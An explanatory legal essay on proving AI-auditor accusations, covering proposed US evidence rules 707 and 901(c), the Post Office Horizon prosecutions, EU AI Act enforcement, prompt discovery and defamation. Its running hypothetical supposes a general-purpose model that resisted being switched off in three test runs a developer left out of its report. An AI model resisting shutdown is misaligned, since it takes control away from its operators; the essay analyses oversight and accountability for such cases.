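Another dispute concerned the link to Rule 702. A witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026 that readers should not have to translate a vocabulary meant for human experts into one for models and algorithms. The committee's reporter answered that different standards would make no sense, because the reliability of the same AI output would then depend on whether an expert testified. That answer is persuasive about which standard to use, but the witness has a point about applying it, and the list in the draft note is largely an attempt to provide the missing translation.

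Rule 707 was not in force at the end of 2026, and it may never be. In May, the committee decided not to publish the revised rule for comment until it had heard from technologists, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. The committee heard from technologists in Boston on 15 October, where panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

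The committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Under this rule, a company that called the log an AI forgery would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The regulator would then have to show that the log was more likely authentic than not. This would stop a company from dismissing every inconvenient record as a fake. But the draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it would not apply to false entries that an employee typed by hand.

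### Proving liability

Most civil claims succeed if they are more likely true than not. In the example of 1,000 institutions, 27 percent of the auditor's accusations are correct, so an accusation would not meet that standard by itself. If a fifth of institutions were dishonest, 82 percent would be correct. A court would still be reluctant to find against a company on that figure alone, because it describes the auditor's accusations as a group rather than the company's conduct.

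The law doesn't always require proof that a deception was deliberate, which is the hardest part of the accusation to establish. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can win a deception case against a business without proving intent, but it must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them.

If the company had sold its machines to a federal agency, the False Claims Act might apply, and the company's knowledge would matter. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth both count as knowledge under the Act, so an author who knew that a full test log existed and chose not to open it before certifying the results could be liable without having seen the failures. In a criminal fraud case, prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt and would need emails, drafts or witnesses to do so.

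### The Post Office Horizon cases

English courts have already shown what happens when judges accept computer evidence without testing it. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmasters who ran the branches make it up. It prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office had brought most of those cases.

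Until 2000, anyone who used computer evidence in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, criticised it as impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Defendants had to produce some evidence that Horizon might be faulty, though not proof, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults.

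Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, where Horizon showed a shortfall of about £74,000. Before her trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of the system's data but got little of it, so their expert could do little more than suggest what might have gone wrong. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

The presumption became much less useful to the Post Office once its opponents could see the records. In a civil case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, the Post Office had to disclose Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems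 in cases where only Horizon's figures showed that money was missing. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

Reform of the presumption itself has been slower. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing it in January 2025, more than five years after Fraser's ruling. It suggested exempting from any reform material that a device merely records, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. As with Rule 707, the drafters have to find wording that covers systems like Horizon without requiring expert evidence for routine records.

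In the Horizon cases, an institution used its own system to accuse individuals. A presumption that computers work properly could also help an institution that is itself accused, as in the shutdown case, because it still holds the system. If the company produced a log with 40 entries, a court would assume the log was complete until someone gave it a reason to doubt this, and most of the reasons would be in the company's files. The company would also be the only one able to say whether its auditor had a history of false alarms.

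It would be fairer to put the burden of proof on whoever can inspect the system. The company should have to explain gaps in its log and produce the auditor's prompt and past errors, because it can do so easily. If the regulator runs the auditor, it should have to show that the auditor is reliable. A presumption that the system works properly also makes little sense for a language model, because a model that invents a log entry may be running exactly as built.

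### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission investigate some accusations without a lawsuit. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind most AI auditors. These powers apply to the developers of those models, so the Commission could not use them against the machinery company in the shutdown case for leaving runs out of a safety report.

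Suppose instead that the product is itself a general-purpose model, sold in the EU, and that the test measures whether the model lets its operators switch it off. The developer reports 40 successful runs, and its own AI auditor finds three more in which the model resisted. The Commission could then proceed in several steps:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer, including records of all 43 runs.
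2. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks on a European scale, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts.
3. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
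4. It can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.
5. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can impose such a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its demands. It has to show only that the developer was negligent, not that it lied. A developer that was asked for the records of every run and sent 40 of 43 could therefore be fined even if no one could prove why the other three were missing.

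The Commission's powers are weaker for proving that the original report was dishonest. An evaluation shows how the model behaves now, but not what the report's author knew in March. If the developer has retrained the model since then, the failures may not reappear. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models don't let the Commission search the developer's offices or question its staff under oath, so it depends on the developer for most documents, much as METR's investigators depended on OpenAI for transcripts.

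Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the EU has the means to supervise AI systems that act on their own. Responsibility is divided between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise, and intermittent checks are badly suited to systems that act continuously. They also criticise the EU AI Act's reliance on disclosure by developers. An AI auditor inside the developer could partly offset that weakness by telling the Commission which document to ask for.

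### The accused's right to inspect and answer

An accused institution needs to know how the auditor produced a finding to answer it properly. Courts have begun to treat an expert's AI prompts as part of the expert's method. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an environmental group suing Shell to hand over its expert's prompts. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

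The same article shows why opponents want prompts. After an explosion at a Houston factory, an expert for the manufacturer 3M produced about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history during his deposition, the questioning under oath before trial. The pages included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later awarded $61.5 million and put 30 percent of the fault on 3M, though nobody can say how much the prompts contributed. A regulator that had told its AI auditor to find anything the company was concealing could expect similar questions.

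According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), Ontario's rules committee has proposed that parties who rely on AI-generated evidence in civil cases disclose the system, its training methods and the prompts. The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected that the existing rules were adequate. An outsider who used a commercial model could easily supply the prompts but would know little about the training.

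Developers may resist disclosure by claiming that details of the model are trade secrets. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that the makers of many of the best forensic tools are reluctant to reveal their methods, although the outcome of a reliability hearing would probably depend on error rates, training data and validation studies. Courts can order disclosure to a few named experts who must keep the material confidential. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access on such terms to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked a murder defendant to DNA evidence. Reading a language model's code would reveal little. The accused company's experts would learn more by running the auditor on the same log with a neutral prompt, and on logs from companies known to be honest.

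The accused can also respond with its own AI evidence. In *AI In The Courtroom*, Steptoe (2026) imagines a fraud defendant offering an AI-produced accounting report to rebut the government's theory, and thinks Rule 707 would give the defendant a clear route to getting it admitted. The report would have to meet the same standard as the accuser's. The other side should also be able to ask how many reports the defendant commissioned before choosing this one.

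In the shutdown case, the company can easily inspect its own auditor, but the regulator needs access, and the company may call the system prompt a trade secret. The regulator can offer to read the prompt in confidence. A claim of secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a prompt from a court, even if it may be a good reason not to publish it.

### Liability for publishing a false accusation

Someone who publishes an AI auditor's false accusation can be liable for defamation, and blaming the AI is unlikely to be a complete defence. In the United States, a person who repeats a defamatory claim is generally responsible for it as if they had made it themselves. The injured party must prove that the claim was false and that the publisher was at fault. A private person usually has to prove only that the publisher was careless, while a public figure must prove that the publisher knew the claim was false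 or had serious doubts about it.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia court in May 2025, shows how these rules can protect a developer. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was false and did not publish it. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had also failed to prove fault or any damage.

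A newspaper that printed the same output as news would be in a weaker position, because it would have removed the warnings and added its own authority. If it knew that only about a quarter of the auditor's accusations were correct, it would struggle to deny that it had serious doubts. Printing the two figures, 40 and 43, with the log entries and the company's reply would be much safer. Readers could then judge the evidence themselves, and the newspaper could rely on the protection US law gives to opinions based on disclosed facts.

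Publishers face a harder test in England, where they usually have to prove that the accusation is true. A company that sues must show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. A publisher that can't prove the accusation may still have a defence if it reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Checking the log before publishing would help to show that this belief was reasonable.

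Many legal systems give more protection to reports made to an authority, to encourage people to come forward. In the United States, people generally lose this protection if they acted maliciously. Parliamentary privilege is broader and covered even the false case studies from Bard. Neither protection was designed for a system that can send thousands of reports in a night. It is unclear whether an operator would be protected if it let its auditor write to regulators unsupervised, knowing that its accusations were often wrong.

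### What the public can infer before a ruling

Lawsuits take years, and the public will form a view before they end. Some of the events that make headlines are weak evidence of dishonesty. A demand for records may mean only that the regulator was suspicious. A judge who refuses to dismiss a complaint has only assumed that its facts are true. A defendant may settle to avoid the cost of a trial. A dismissal doesn't prove innocence either. The Integra decisions, for example, never established whether the hospitals' coding was honest.

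The accused institution's response to a specific request is often more informative, but only if honest and dishonest institutions would tend to respond differently. Suppose the probability that a company is dishonest is 27 percent after an accusation, and the company then refuses to publish its test log. If 90 percent of dishonest companies would refuse, but so would 60 percent of honest ones on their lawyers' advice, the probability rises only to 36 percent. If the regulator instead offers to read the log in confidence, and 90 percent of dishonest companies but only 10 percent of honest ones would still refuse, a refusal raises the probability from 27 to 77 percent.

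The public can also believe part of an accusation. If the regulator has published the log and the company accepts that it is genuine, people can reasonably conclude that the safety report left out three failed runs, whatever stage the lawsuit has reached. They would need other evidence, such as an email from the report's author discussing the failures, before concluding that anyone had lied.
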